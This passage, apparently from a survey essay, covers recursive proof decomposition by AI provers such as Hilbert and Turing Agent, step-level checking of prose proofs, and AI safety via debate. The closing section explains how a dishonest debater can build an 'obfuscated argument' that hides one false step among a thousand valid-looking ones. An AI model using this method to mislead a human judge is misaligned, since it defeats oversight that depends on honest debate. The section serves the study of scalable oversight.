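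This is a good explanation for at least part of the difference, but the groups also differed in other ways. The formalizers included many experts and could spend days on a lemma, return to it later and ask for help. Ought's volunteers had little practice, and some lacked the skill for the problems. A fairer comparison would use relay programmers of similar skill, give them exact specifications for each function and automatic tests, and remove the ten-minute limit.

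Tao's fame also helped. Massot remarked that if Scholze or Tao starts a project, fifteen people join at once, and that "It simply doesn't work otherwise". Volunteers had just finished formalizing a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the work had gone much more slowly without that rush of helpers. Massot also noted that at least 2,000 new mathematics papers appeared online during the three weeks of Tao's project. The conjecture's proof was also unusually convenient to formalize because it was short and used fairly elementary methods.

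For a longer proof, writing the blueprint also becomes a group task. Tao (2023) wrote most of his blueprint before the formalization began, but expected that a larger project would need a significant number of people to write one. Kevin Buzzard, who was planning to formalize the full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, asked for a new colour in the dependency graph to mark statements that had neither a formal proof nor a detailed informal one. Someone who understands that part of the proof has to write the lemmas for such a statement before volunteers can claim them.

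## AI provers that split theorems recursively

In Tao's project, a mathematician wrote the lemmas and volunteers proved them. Several AI systems now do both jobs. Their language models propose lemmas for a theorem and try to prove each one, and Lean checks the results. The systems split any lemma that is still too hard, and continue until every piece has a proof or the budget runs out.

One of these systems, Hilbert, pairs a general-purpose model with a specialized prover. General-purpose models reason well in prose but struggle to write long formal proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proved only 49 per cent of a standard set of competition problems in Lean, even with 16,384 attempts at each. Specialized provers, trained on Lean proofs, are good at proving a single statement but poor at using known theorems and correcting errors. In Hilbert, Gemini plans the proof and the specialized prover tries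 each piece first.

### From a theorem to its lemmas

Hilbert starts with a theorem that someone has already stated in Lean. Varambally and colleagues describe this procedure:

1. The prover makes four attempts at a complete proof. If Lean accepts one, Hilbert stops.
2. Otherwise, Gemini writes up to five search queries. For each, a search engine returns the five closest matches in Mathlib, and Gemini keeps the relevant ones.
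3. Gemini writes a detailed proof in prose.
4. Gemini turns the prose into a Lean sketch, with `sorry` in place of the proof of each intermediate claim. Lean checks the sketch, and Gemini corrects any errors.
5. Gemini rewrites each claim as a separate theorem, called a subgoal.
6. Gemini writes a proof of the original theorem that uses the subgoals, and Lean checks it.
7. The prover makes four attempts at each subgoal. If they all fail, Gemini judges whether the subgoal is true and provable. If not, Hilbert revises the sketch. If so, Gemini tries to write a short proof itself.
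8. Any subgoal that still has no proof goes back to step 2 as a theorem in its own right, up to five levels deep.

Context can get lost in step 5. A claim in the middle of a proof can use everything above it, but a separate theorem must list its premises, and Gemini sometimes leaves one out. Another common fault comes from subtraction in Lean's natural numbers, where 2 − 5 equals 0 because natural numbers can't be negative, so a subgoal can look true on paper but be false in Lean.

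A problem from a 2002 American school competition shows a complete split. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is a whole number for some positive integer n, and Hilbert had to prove that n is 42. It used four lemmas:

```text
1.  1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n = (41n + 42) / 42n
2.  42n divides 41n + 42
3.  for every k, if 41n + 42 = k × 42n, then k = 1
4.  for the k in this proof, k = 1
```

The first lemma only adds fractions. The second follows from the first because the sum is a whole number. In the third, k can't be 0, and if it were 2 or more, the right side would be at least 84n, which is larger than 41n + 42 for every positive n. So k is 1, which gives 41n + 42 = 42n, so n = 42.

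A much larger specialized prover had failed on this problem in more than 8,000 attempts, whereas Hilbert proved it with only one level of splitting. The fourth lemma just applies the third to a particular k. It is superfluous but not wrong, so Lean accepted it.

### What the splitting adds

Varambally and colleagues tested Hilbert on miniF2F, a set of 244 high-school competition problems. Every row below uses Goedel-Prover-V2 as the prover, and Hilbert's planner is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

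| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Prover alone, 4 attempts | 75% |
| Prover alone, 8,192 attempts | 92.2% |
| Hilbert, up to 2 levels of splitting | 98.4% |
| Hilbert, up to 5 levels of splitting | 99.2% |

Turning off all splitting lowered Hilbert's score by 24 percentage points, because it left only the prover's four attempts. This comparison exaggerates the value of splitting, since turning it off also removes Gemini, the search engine and most of the computation. The second row shows that extra attempts alone recover most of those points. Allowing five levels of splitting instead of two solved only two more problems.

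Splitting seems to matter more on PutnamBench, a set of 660 problems from an undergraduate competition. Hilbert solved 462, or 70 per cent, while Goedel-Prover-V2 alone had solved 86 of the 644 problems in an earlier version. But Hilbert's result came from repeated runs with no fixed budget, and with one run per problem it solved 55.9 per cent. Other systems have since scored higher than Hilbert. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) cites a score of nearly 88 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5.

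Hilbert's results depend heavily on the planner. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, Hilbert solved only 88 PutnamBench problems, about as many as the prover alone. In 87 per cent of the failures, the last step to fail was writing the sketch. With Gemini, the largest group of failures, 45 per cent, came later, when Hilbert had a workable split but couldn't prove one of the subgoals.

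Another team got far lower scores from Hilbert. In *DreamProver*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own system on 66 number-theory problems from PutnamBench. Hilbert solved seven with Gemini 2.5 Pro and eight with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team limited Hilbert to two levels of splitting to save computation, and these problems may be harder than average. Even so, the gap suggests that Hilbert's 70 per cent score depends heavily on how much computation it gets.

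### Scoring a proposed split

Goedel-Code-Prover, which proves that programs meet their specifications, calculates a score for whether a split makes a theorem easier to prove, which Lean doesn't measure. In one of Goedel-Code-Prover's tasks, a program receives a list in which one number appears once and every other number appears twice. The theorem states that the program returns the number that appears once.

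A split scores zero if it fails Lean's check or the random tests for false lemmas. Otherwise, the score depends on how much simpler the lemmas are. Li and colleagues measure this by counting operators, such as "and", "for all" and the functions that act on lists. If the theorem has d operators and the lemmas have d₁, d₂ and so on, the score S is:

```text
D  =  T × log( exp(d₁/T) + exp(d₂/T) + ... )
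S  =  1 − D/d,  or 0 if that is negative
```

T is a constant. D is never smaller than the operator count of the most complex lemma, so one hard lemma can give an otherwise good split a low score. In the example, the theorem has 18 operators and a split gives lemmas with 7 and 8. If T is 1, D is about 8.3 and the score is 0.54.

The earlier split of "12 divides m" into "1 divides m" and "12 divides m" would score zero, because the second lemma has as many operators as the theorem.

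The score is only a rough guide, because a short statement, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, can be very hard to prove. Li and colleagues list the operator count among their method's limitations, but it worked well on the programs they studied. When a task that the system solved on the Verina benchmark is compared with one that it didn't, the underlying measure of complexity rates the unsolved task as more complex about 90 per cent of the time.

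The system proved 62 per cent of 427 tasks, compared with 24 per cent for the best rival, although the system used a different and larger search budget. Changing one component at a time gives a better idea of what splitting contributes. On Verina, Gemini 3 Flash proved 20 per cent of the tasks when it had to write whole proofs and 54 per cent when GPT-5.2-Pro supplied the lemmas. The system's own model, which learned both to supply lemmas and to prove them, reached 69 per cent.

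Inspired by Hilbert, Tan built a similar system for verified programs. Adding recursive splitting and a component that revises failed proofs raised the success rate on a pilot set from 46 to 69 per cent, with the same underlying model. On a larger set, the system solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks.

Random tests can also catch false theorems before any splitting. They showed that 47 of the theorems in the 427 tasks were false, so either the program or its specification contained a mistake. Of these 47, 24 came from the 238 tasks whose programs GPT-5.2 had written, even though Li and colleagues had checked those programs by hand.

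### Failed splits and wasted lemmas

In Goedel-Code-Prover, Lean rejected 45 to 59 per cent of the attempted splits, depending on the benchmark, because the proof of the theorem from the lemmas failed. In 32 to 46 per cent of runs, random tests found at least one false lemma.

Li, Zhu and Ren (2026) trace in *MerLean-Prover* how a plan changes as its parts fail. Their system proved 10 of 23 theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams and all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. One of the 10 was a theorem of Burnside about groups of permutations. The first plan for proving it contained six statements, including the theorem itself. Lean accepted a proof of one lemma, but a model that compared the lemma's Lean version with the plan found it weaker than the plan required. Another lemma was false because it lacked a hypothesis. As the system repaired these lemmas and split others,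 the plan grew to 12 statements, then 21, then 32.

MerLean-Prover plans in prose and proves the lemmas first. Without the comparison, the weakened lemma would probably have gone unnoticed until a later proof needed the missing part. Hilbert checks the assembly early, so it would find this kind of problem sooner.

A bad plan can also succeed but make the proof longer and slower to find. MerLean-Prover proved the Banach–Stone theorem, a result in functional analysis, in eight runs that averaged 16 statements and just under four hours. In another run, the plan grew to 58 statements and the proof took 17 hours. Li, Zhu and Ren suspect that the system had chosen an approach with little support in Mathlib. The proof was still valid, so Lean's check would not show that the plan was inefficient.

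The lemmas that survive are often of little use elsewhere because, Zhang and colleagues argue, systems like Hilbert tailor them too closely to a single theorem. DreamProver groups similar lemmas from past attempts, writes more general versions and keeps the most used in a library of fewer than 100. With this library and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it solved 16 of 66 number-theory problems, while Hilbert solved seven. This is promising, but DreamProver's developers were comparing their own system with a restricted version of Hilbert.

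Long proofs are another drawback of this approach. Hilbert's PutnamBench proofs average 1,454 lines, and the longest has more than 15,000. Lean can check them all, but someone who wants to understand why a theorem is true has to find the few lemmas that contain the main ideas.

### Turing Agent

All these provers need a formal theorem to start from, but research papers state their theorems in prose. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a system that also writes the formal statement. Most of the team works at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and the results below come from the team's own evaluation.

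One kind of agent translates statements into Lean, and another proves them. The first searches Mathlib and a computer-science library for suitable definitions, writes any that are missing and states the theorem. After Lean checks the syntax and types, a language model compares the Lean version with the original for changes in the assumptions, the conclusion or the order of phrases such as "for every" and "there exists". The order matters because "every lock has a key that opens it" is a much weaker claim than "there is a key that opens every lock". Once the main theorem passes this review, its statement stays fixed.

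The proving agent follows the informal proof and splits the theorem when it can't prove it directly. As in Hilbert, Lean has to verify that the child statements imply the parent before the system accepts the split. Each child can then go to a different agent, which proves it or splits it again.

Turing Agent stores the claims in a dependency graph, like the one in Tao's blueprint. It also keeps a record of useful theorems and failed attempts, which would otherwise disappear when it shortens an agent's history to fit the model's context window. At the end, an independent kernel checks the full proof, and a model compares it with the original argument.

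The system doesn't review the meaning of every lemma, because doing so would take many more model calls. The proving agent requests a review when a definition is new or a claim's assumptions are unclear. This is reasonable for lemmas. If an agent misreads a lemma in the paper, but its version can be proved in Lean and helps prove the parent, the main theorem is still sound. The mistake wastes time only if it sends the proof in the wrong direction. Misreading the main theorem is much more serious, because Lean would then certify a claim that the paper doesn't make.

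### Statements that compile but mean something else

Chen and colleagues tested the two jobs separately. The first test was to translate 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, judged that it preserved the meaning.

| Underlying model | Compiled | Judged faithful | Claude Code, judged faithful |
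|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 97.2% | 57.3% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.3% | 61.5% | 29.4% |

Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, ran on the same two models and was the strongest rival. Turing Agent did much better, but when it ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-6.1 Sol still rejected 54 of its 142 translations that compiled. Turing Agent is designed to return a statement only after its own review has passed it, so either that review missed many errors or GPT-6.1 Sol rejected some correct translations. Expert judgements of the same 143 statements would help to settle which.

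In the second test, the system had to prove 248 theorems already stated in Lean. Turing Agent proved about 83 per cent with either model. With GLM-5.3, it was 2.4 points ahead of Claude Code, but with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code was ahead by 86.7 to 82.7 per cent. On this evidence, Turing Agent's elaborate system for splitting theorems has no clear advantage over a general coding agent.

The test didn't require much splitting, though, because people had already found most of the decomposition. Its theorems came from two existing projects, including the Tao-led formalization of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, and the agents could use each project's lemmas. Tao's group finished its proof in 2023, so the models may also have seen it in training.

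### Three unfinished proofs

Chen and colleagues then turned to OpenAI's collection of 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, released in October 2026. Of its 121 problems in theoretical computer science, 22 had no complete Lean proof. The team describes three that Turing Agent finished but gives no success rate for the 22. In each of the three cases, the system started with the informal proof and a partial formalization by OpenAI.

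The first problem concerns formulas in which the order of multiplication matters. For example, xy − yx is zero for all numbers x and y, but not for all matrices. The theorem gives a single list of matrices that is enough to show that any non-zero formula up to a given size is non-zero. The manuscript's main result is about number systems such as arithmetic modulo a prime, but Turing Agent proved only a companion result for systems like the rational numbers.

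OpenAI had already formalized the central argument for this companion result. Turing Agent planned eight subgoals to rebuild that argument, then found the existing theorem and dropped all eight. The rest of its work connected two ways of representing formulas in Lean.

The second problem is about random networks in which each edge joins three or more points. It bounds how unpredictable a property of the network is by how much the property depends on individual edges. At one point, Lean kept running out of time on a long sum full of definitions about these networks. Turing Agent instead proved a general fact about any non-negative numbers aᵢ and bᵢ and any positive L:

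```text
(sum of the bᵢ for which aᵢ > L)  ≤  (1/L) × (sum of all aᵢ × bᵢ)
```

Each bᵢ on the left is at most aᵢ × bᵢ / L, because aᵢ is larger than L. Proving this lemma requires no knowledge of networks, and applying it to the original sum gave the bound the system needed. In all, Turing Agent proved 27 auxiliary claims for this problem.

The third problem was the hardest. Suppose someone has n yes-or-no variables and keeps adding random conditions, each on three of the variables, until no choice of values meets them all. The theorem bounds the variance of the number of conditions needed by a constant times n. The bound in OpenAI's formal proof had an extra factor of log n. Turing Agent first tried to reuse the method from that proof, found that the logarithm remained, and switched to an argument that tracks a different quantity as the conditions accumulate. It proved 108 auxiliary claims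 in the process.

Turing Agent proves some claims that the final proof never uses. In the network problem, for example, it proved two results and then used more general tools instead. Goedel-Code-Prover's rule that the parent's proof must use every lemma would prevent some of this waste, but not when a later change of plan makes a lemma unnecessary. The unused claims don't make the theorem less certain, but Chen and colleagues suggest better planning to avoid them.

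## Mathematical proofs in prose, checked step by step

The AI provers in the previous section use Lean to check each step. Mathematicians still write most proofs in prose, where a reader or a language model has to judge the steps. A prose proof and its formal version express the same mathematics, so comparing them varies only the language.

### Four sentences from a textbook

Rolle's theorem says that a smooth curve that starts and ends at the same height must be level somewhere in between. More precisely, f is a continuous function on the interval from a to b, f(a) = f(b), and f has a slope at every point strictly between a and b. The theorem says that the slope, written f′(c), is 0 at some such point c. A textbook might prove it like this:

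1. If f is constant, any c between a and b will do.
2. Otherwise, assume without loss of generality that f is somewhere greater than f(a).
3. By the extreme value theorem, f has a maximum at some point c.
4. Hence f′(c) = 0.

The proof is correct, but someone who sees only sentence 4, and knows only that f has its maximum at c, should reject that sentence. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, f(x) = x has its maximum at 1, where its slope is 1. Sentence 4 depends on c being neither a nor b. The reader has to work this out from sentence 2, which makes the maximum greater than f(a), and from the theorem's premise that f(a) = f(b). The reader also has to remember that f has a slope at c, which rules out a sharp peak like the one −|x| has at 0.

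Sentence 3 cites the extreme value theorem without stating its conditions. The function must be continuous on an interval that includes both endpoints. For example, 1/x has no maximum on the interval from 0 to 1 if 0 is excluded, because it grows without limit near 0.

Sentence 2 skips the case where f never rises above f(a) and only dips below it. "Without loss of generality" means the reader can handle this case by replacing f with −f, which satisfies the same premises and is level at the same points. This would not work if the theorem claimed that the curve has a peak between a and b, because a curve that only dips has none.

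In the notation introduced earlier for formal judgements, sentence 4 becomes:

```text
a < c < b,   f(x) ≤ f(c) for every x from a to b,   f has a slope at c   ⊢   f′(c) = 0
```

The prose contains only the part after the ⊢ sign.

A reader can spot some faulty steps without any context. *ProofFlow* (2025) lists flaws in a collection of prose proofs, including the claim that 3a³ − 3a²b − 3ab² + 3b³ equals (a² − b²)(a − b). Multiplying out shows that the left side is three times the right. The paper also lists an argument by induction that confuses the starting case with the step from smaller numbers to larger ones, which a reader has to compare several sentences to notice.

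### How much longer formal proofs are

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the prose version. *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020) calls it "highly inexact" because some mathematicians write down far more detail than others.

Published figures range from below 1 to about 25. For two theorems in combinatorics, *Formalising Szemerédi's Regularity Lemma and Roth's Theorem on Arithmetic Progressions in Isabelle/HOL* (2022) estimates a factor of about four. For Gödel's incompleteness theorems, *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) compares 12,400 lines of Isabelle with roughly 1,050 lines of prose, a factor of 12. *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) reports the highest figures, from 13 to 25, for three groups of results, and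 attributes them to the many intermediate arguments that the published proofs left out.

At the other extreme, *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) presents a formal proof slightly shorter than the original paper, even though 53 of its 240 lines prove things the paper didn't. An existing library already contained the background theory, and Isabelle's automatic tools found many of the small steps. The factor therefore depends on the library and the tools as well as how much the prose omits.

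It also depends on what one counts. For one development in the proof assistant Mizar, *A simplified framework for first-order languages and its formalization in Mizar* (2012) reports a factor of 5.4, which falls to 3.3 when both texts are compressed, so part of the extra length is repetition. The Metamath system stores every inference instead of instructions for finding it, and *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (2016) estimates factors of 7.67 and 19.9 for its two theorems there.

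De Bruijn thought it more important that the factor stayed constant. *Univalent Foundations and the UniMath Library* (2017) quotes his remark that it might be 10 or 20 but did not rise as a translation moved further into a book. His observation suggests that, at least in very carefully written mathematics, later steps don't need more context spelled out than earlier ones, presumably because later chapters can reuse definitions and lemmas that are already formal.

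When Tao's volunteers formalized the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in 2023, the extra material went into separately named statements and definitions. According to *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026), the prose version has about 13,000 words, with 17 labelled results, 67 numbered formulas and some definitions. The formal version has at least ten times as many named statements and definitions as the prose version has results, formulas and definitions combined.

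### Errors that formalizing found

In October 2023, Tao was formalizing his own paper *A Maclaurin type inequality* when Lean required a proof that n − 3 was positive. He had assumed only that n was greater than 2. The paper used the expression

```text
½ log( (n − 1) / (n − k − 1) )
```

which divides by zero when n = 3 and k = 2. The argument still worked for larger n, so Tao repaired it by handling small values of n with a cruder method and adjusting some constants. A human reader could easily accept "n greater than 2" and never try n = 3 in that particular formula.

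Other formalizations have found similar problems. The Gödel formalization followed an unusually detailed published proof by Stanisław Świerczkowski, who spends much of one section proving facts about substitution for objects that don't exist. The formalization of Szemerédi's and Roth's theorems uncovered minor inaccuracies in standard presentations. In all three cases the theorems still held. These examples don't show how often published proofs are wrong, because people tend to formalize important theorems whose proofs many experts have already read.

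### Training models to judge steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, was an influential early attempt to check prose steps automatically. The researchers trained a model on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps in AI-written solutions. When this model chose among many solutions to each competition problem, it picked one with the right answer 78 per cent of the time. A model trained only on whether final answers were right did so 72 per cent of the time.

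That test rewards correct answers, even though a bad argument can end in the right number. Many proofs have no final number. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models had written to recent olympiad problems. They marked 780 steps as wrong, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake.

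GPT-5, the best of the 29 models tested, had a balanced accuracy of 86.5 per cent on single steps. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on correct and wrong steps, so guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-5 scored only 70.6 per cent when asked to name the first wrong step, but 76.7 per cent when it had to judge every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected. The weaker models failed mainly by accepting almost every step.

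Pandit and colleagues describe two typical cases in which one of the better open models failed to catch an error in a proof. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 had divided a proof into cases and left some out. Both times, the checking model could see the support for the claim but did not notice that it was insufficient. Ought's judges made the same kind of mistake with the film banned in China.

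### Grading a whole proof

A grader who finds a bad step must also judge how serious it is. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has annotators separate recoverable errors, such as a small algebraic slip, from fatal ones, which break the chain of reasoning. Annotators can ignore everything after the first fatal error.

An error in a lemma does not always affect a paper's main result. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) includes corrections to two research papers. In one, the author reports that a lemma contained a mistaken calculation but that the main results were unchanged. In the other, the author reports that the proof of a lemma was wrong and that the author no longer knew whether the main result was true. A checker would need to know how each paper used its lemma to tell these cases apart.

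Language models are poor at checking proofs written in prose. *QEDBENCH* (2026) finds that they grade a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a proof about networks 0.9 out of 1 even though the proof omitted the necessary assumption that the network was connected. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that its own grader was too generous by more than one point on 10.8 per cent of proofs and too harsh on 12.2 per cent. The grader repeatedly treated a false claim that ruined the whole method as a "missing justification" worth partial credit.

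*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) gives the example of a student's solution to a problem about sharing out cupcakes. The student defined a network wrongly, then applied Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for matching everyone with a suitable partner. The theorem is true, but applying it to the wrong network proved nothing about the problem. Models that followed a marking scheme item by item still awarded credit for the later parts. Taking a majority of several gradings didn't help, because they all contained nearly the same mistake.

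### Restating the premises of each step

Barkallah and colleagues try to give prose some of the structure of a formal proof. A language model first rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, taking the results the module cites as given but checking that their conditions hold. In a final call, the model decides which objections are serious.

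In one olympiad solution, an early proposition shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all non-zero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. Neither statement looks odd on its own, but the proposition appears beside the rewritten lemma, and the model detected the mismatch.

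The hardest test used 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research and experts referee the answers. The referees had found 24 errors in these proofs. In a single run, the method found 66 per cent of them, while a model that read the original proof found 54 per cent. About three-quarters of each method's objections were correct. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected mistakes, each method still missed roughly 40 per cent of the known errors after eight runs.

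Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tracks the source of each premise more closely. For every step, an AI agent lists the local assumptions and results from the proof, the outside theorems, and the trivial facts that the step needs. Local assumptions expire when their part of the proof ends. For example, the assumption that n is odd should expire after the odd case. The agent must give a proof or a precise source for each outside theorem and check that it applies. The agent can leave a step open if it can neither justify nor refute it, but it accepts the proof only if every step passes.

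Sun tested this on 21 proofs, also from First Proof problems, with three runs per method:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4 reads the whole proof, with strict instructions | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4 checks one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Agent that tracks premises | 8 | 10 |

The last two methods both judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, so the list of premises did not improve overall accuracy. It may have made the agent less likely to accept a flawed proof, since only the agent rejected all of them, but that difference comes from a single proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when simply asked to find flaws, although Sun suspects it had learned from published discussions of the problems.

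All three of the agent's mistakes were rejections of valid proofs that relied on unstated conventions. Two of the proofs divided by matrix entries that specialists take to be positive in this setting, though the stated condition allowed them to be zero. The third relied on a group being "linear", which specialists would assume but the general definition doesn't guarantee. The agent accepted this third proof when Sun gave it a reference solution and the problem's original conditions.

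Chen and colleagues describe two other systems that supply this kind of context. TCS-Bench gives its grading model a reference proof and calibrates the model's judgements against examples graded by experts. In Danus, many AI workers build a proof together and share a graph of established facts. A separate model reviews each fact, but any error it misses becomes a premise for the other workers.

### Translating single steps into Lean

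*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check parts of a prose proof without formalizing all of it. A language model divides the proof into small steps, about 16 on average, and records which assumptions hold before and after each one. It selects about five that look suspicious and turns them into precise claims. An agent translates each claim into Lean and tries to prove it, or to refute it if it looks false.

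In one example, a solution reached the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concluded that a = 4/3. Lean confirmed that this was wrong. Wang and colleagues explain the error by writing that adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 24, so a = 4/5. The correct sum is 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. Their formal refutation is sound, but Lean did not check the written explanation.

A Lean proof can mislead if it reaches the right conclusion by another route that skips the faulty step, or if the translation differs in meaning from the prose. Wang and colleagues therefore have a model score each translation for faithfulness and discard those with low scores. In a human audit of 135 translations, this filter accepted 105 of the 115 faithful ones, but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones.

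The main test used 350 proofs in algebra and number theory, of which 197 contained an error. The task was to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. Removing parts of the system changed its accuracy as follows:

| Version, all with GPT-5.4 | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4% |
| No Lean or automatic arithmetic | 73.4% |
| Model reads the proof once, no system | 72.3% |
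| Weaker or no faithfulness filter | 70.9% |
| No division into smaller transitions | 60.9% |

With the faithfulness filter off or relaxed, the system did slightly worse than a model that only read the proof, so formal evidence about the wrong claim is apparently worse than no formal evidence.

The full system and the simple reading each accepted 8 of the 197 flawed proofs, but the full system wrongly rejected only 14 of the 153 correct proofs, compared with 33 for the simple reading. It was also better at locating errors, although in 43 of its 65 remaining failures it detected that the proof was flawed but identified the wrong step. It used 137 times as many tokens as the simple reading.

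### Inside a step or between steps

None of these studies separates the errors models miss within a step from those they miss between steps, so the evidence is indirect. The clearest sign that links between steps matter comes from *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), which audited eight AI-written research proofs. All eight failed by "premise smuggling", in which an argument relies on a crucial claim that nobody has justified. The step that uses the claim may still follow from it.

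Barkallah and colleagues used the Hard2Verify solutions to test how much context a checker needs. A model given only the problem and one step did worst, both at finding wrong steps and at avoiding false alarms. This exaggerates how much isolation hurts checking, because the labels count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and a model can't detect that mistake without the earlier steps.

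Showing the model the entire solution while it judged one step at a time worked better, but the model still flagged too few wrong steps. This method needed six rounds, about 56 calls per solution, to find as many wrong steps as a model that read the solution once and judged all its steps together. The modules with restated premises gave the best balance of errors found and false alarms, and the text in each call did not grow with the length of the proof. On this evidence, giving a checker the right premises helps more than giving it the whole solution.

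The module checks were not enough by themselves. When Barkallah and colleagues accepted every objection from these checks, the results were worse than those from a single reading of the original proof. The final call had been removing objections that came from the rewriting and catching errors that the checks had missed.

Rewriting can also hide a mistake. If the model had restated the proposition about S as "all non-zero members have the same sign", the lemma that used it would have looked sound. Barkallah and colleagues therefore compare each module with the original proof and have the model rewrite any that differ. Leaving out this comparison made the results only slightly worse.

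## Debates in which no single flawed step can be found

In debate, a second model argues against the first and wins by exposing its mistakes, whereas the checkers in the previous section had to find the mistakes in a finished proof by themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. Ought's game with a judge and two experts was a version of this played by people. The debaters follow one disputed point down to a claim small enough for the judge to settle, so the judge hears only one branch of what could be an enormous tree of arguments. Irving and colleagues' hopes for debate depend on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they expect to hold in some settings and not in others.

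Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024. The correct count is 172, with 97 below 512 and 75 above. Alice has to give a count for each half, and if her counts add up to 173, at least one is wrong. The other debater, Bob, points to a wrong count, and Alice divides that half again. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and test that number for primality.

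Bob can play this way only if he knows which half Alice has miscounted. He can count the primes below 1,024 himself, but nobody could count all the primes below a number with hundreds of digits. Irving and colleagues prove that a judge with little computing power could use debate to settle a very large class of problems, but the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

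### One false step in a thousand

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can support a false claim with a long argument in which very few steps are wrong and neither side knows which ones. They call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't say where the argument fails.

Their example from logic shows how to build one. Let F be the false claim. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that is equally likely to be true or false, then argues for F from two subclaims (⇒ means "implies"):

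```text
1.  A
2.  A ⇒ F
```

If both are true, F is true, so the split is valid. Since F is false, exactly one of the subclaims is false: the first if A is false, the second if A is true. The dishonest debater then picks two more unsettled statements, B and C, and splits each subclaim again:

```text
1.1   B ⇒ A
1.2   (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
2.1   C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
2.2   (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
```

An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. Exactly one of the four is therefore false, and which one depends on A, B and C:

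| A | Other statement | False step |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 |

After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, and 1,023 of them are true. Every split is valid, so a judge who checks whether each parent claim follows from its children will find nothing wrong.

An argument full of irrelevant statements would look suspicious, so a debater needs more natural ones. In Barnes and Christiano's method, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. After many such choices, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

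### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano discovered the problem in debates between people about physics questions. They chose judges who passed a short test of attention and reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debated questions would be hard for them.

By then the researchers had changed the rules to block several simpler tricks. Debaters had to list their claims, which made it harder to evade a question. If a debater's claims were all true but misleading together, the opponent could challenge the inference instead of a claim. This rule would have let Ought's second expert explain the problem with the film banned in China. Questions about what a word meant went to a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, to stop debaters from changing its meaning halfway through.

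Debaters could still make obfuscated arguments after all these changes. Barnes and Christiano give examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and as far as they could tell, debaters could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. The early splits gave no clue about which half contained the mistake, and the only obvious way to find it was to look at every node. Barnes and Christiano published no success rate and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the examples don't show how often such arguments would defeat a strong opponent.

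Honest arguments could look much the same. Two honest trees had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement about any leaf was between roughly 100 per cent and 96 per cent. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side, which is difficult for someone who has just got an easy physics question wrong.

### Doubt with nothing to attack

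The honest debater can truthfully say that one of the 1,024 leaves is false and that each is 99.9 per cent likely to be true. But the debate has to continue with one leaf. If the honest debater picks it at random, the judge will find it true in 1,023 debates out of 1,024, and the false claim will win.

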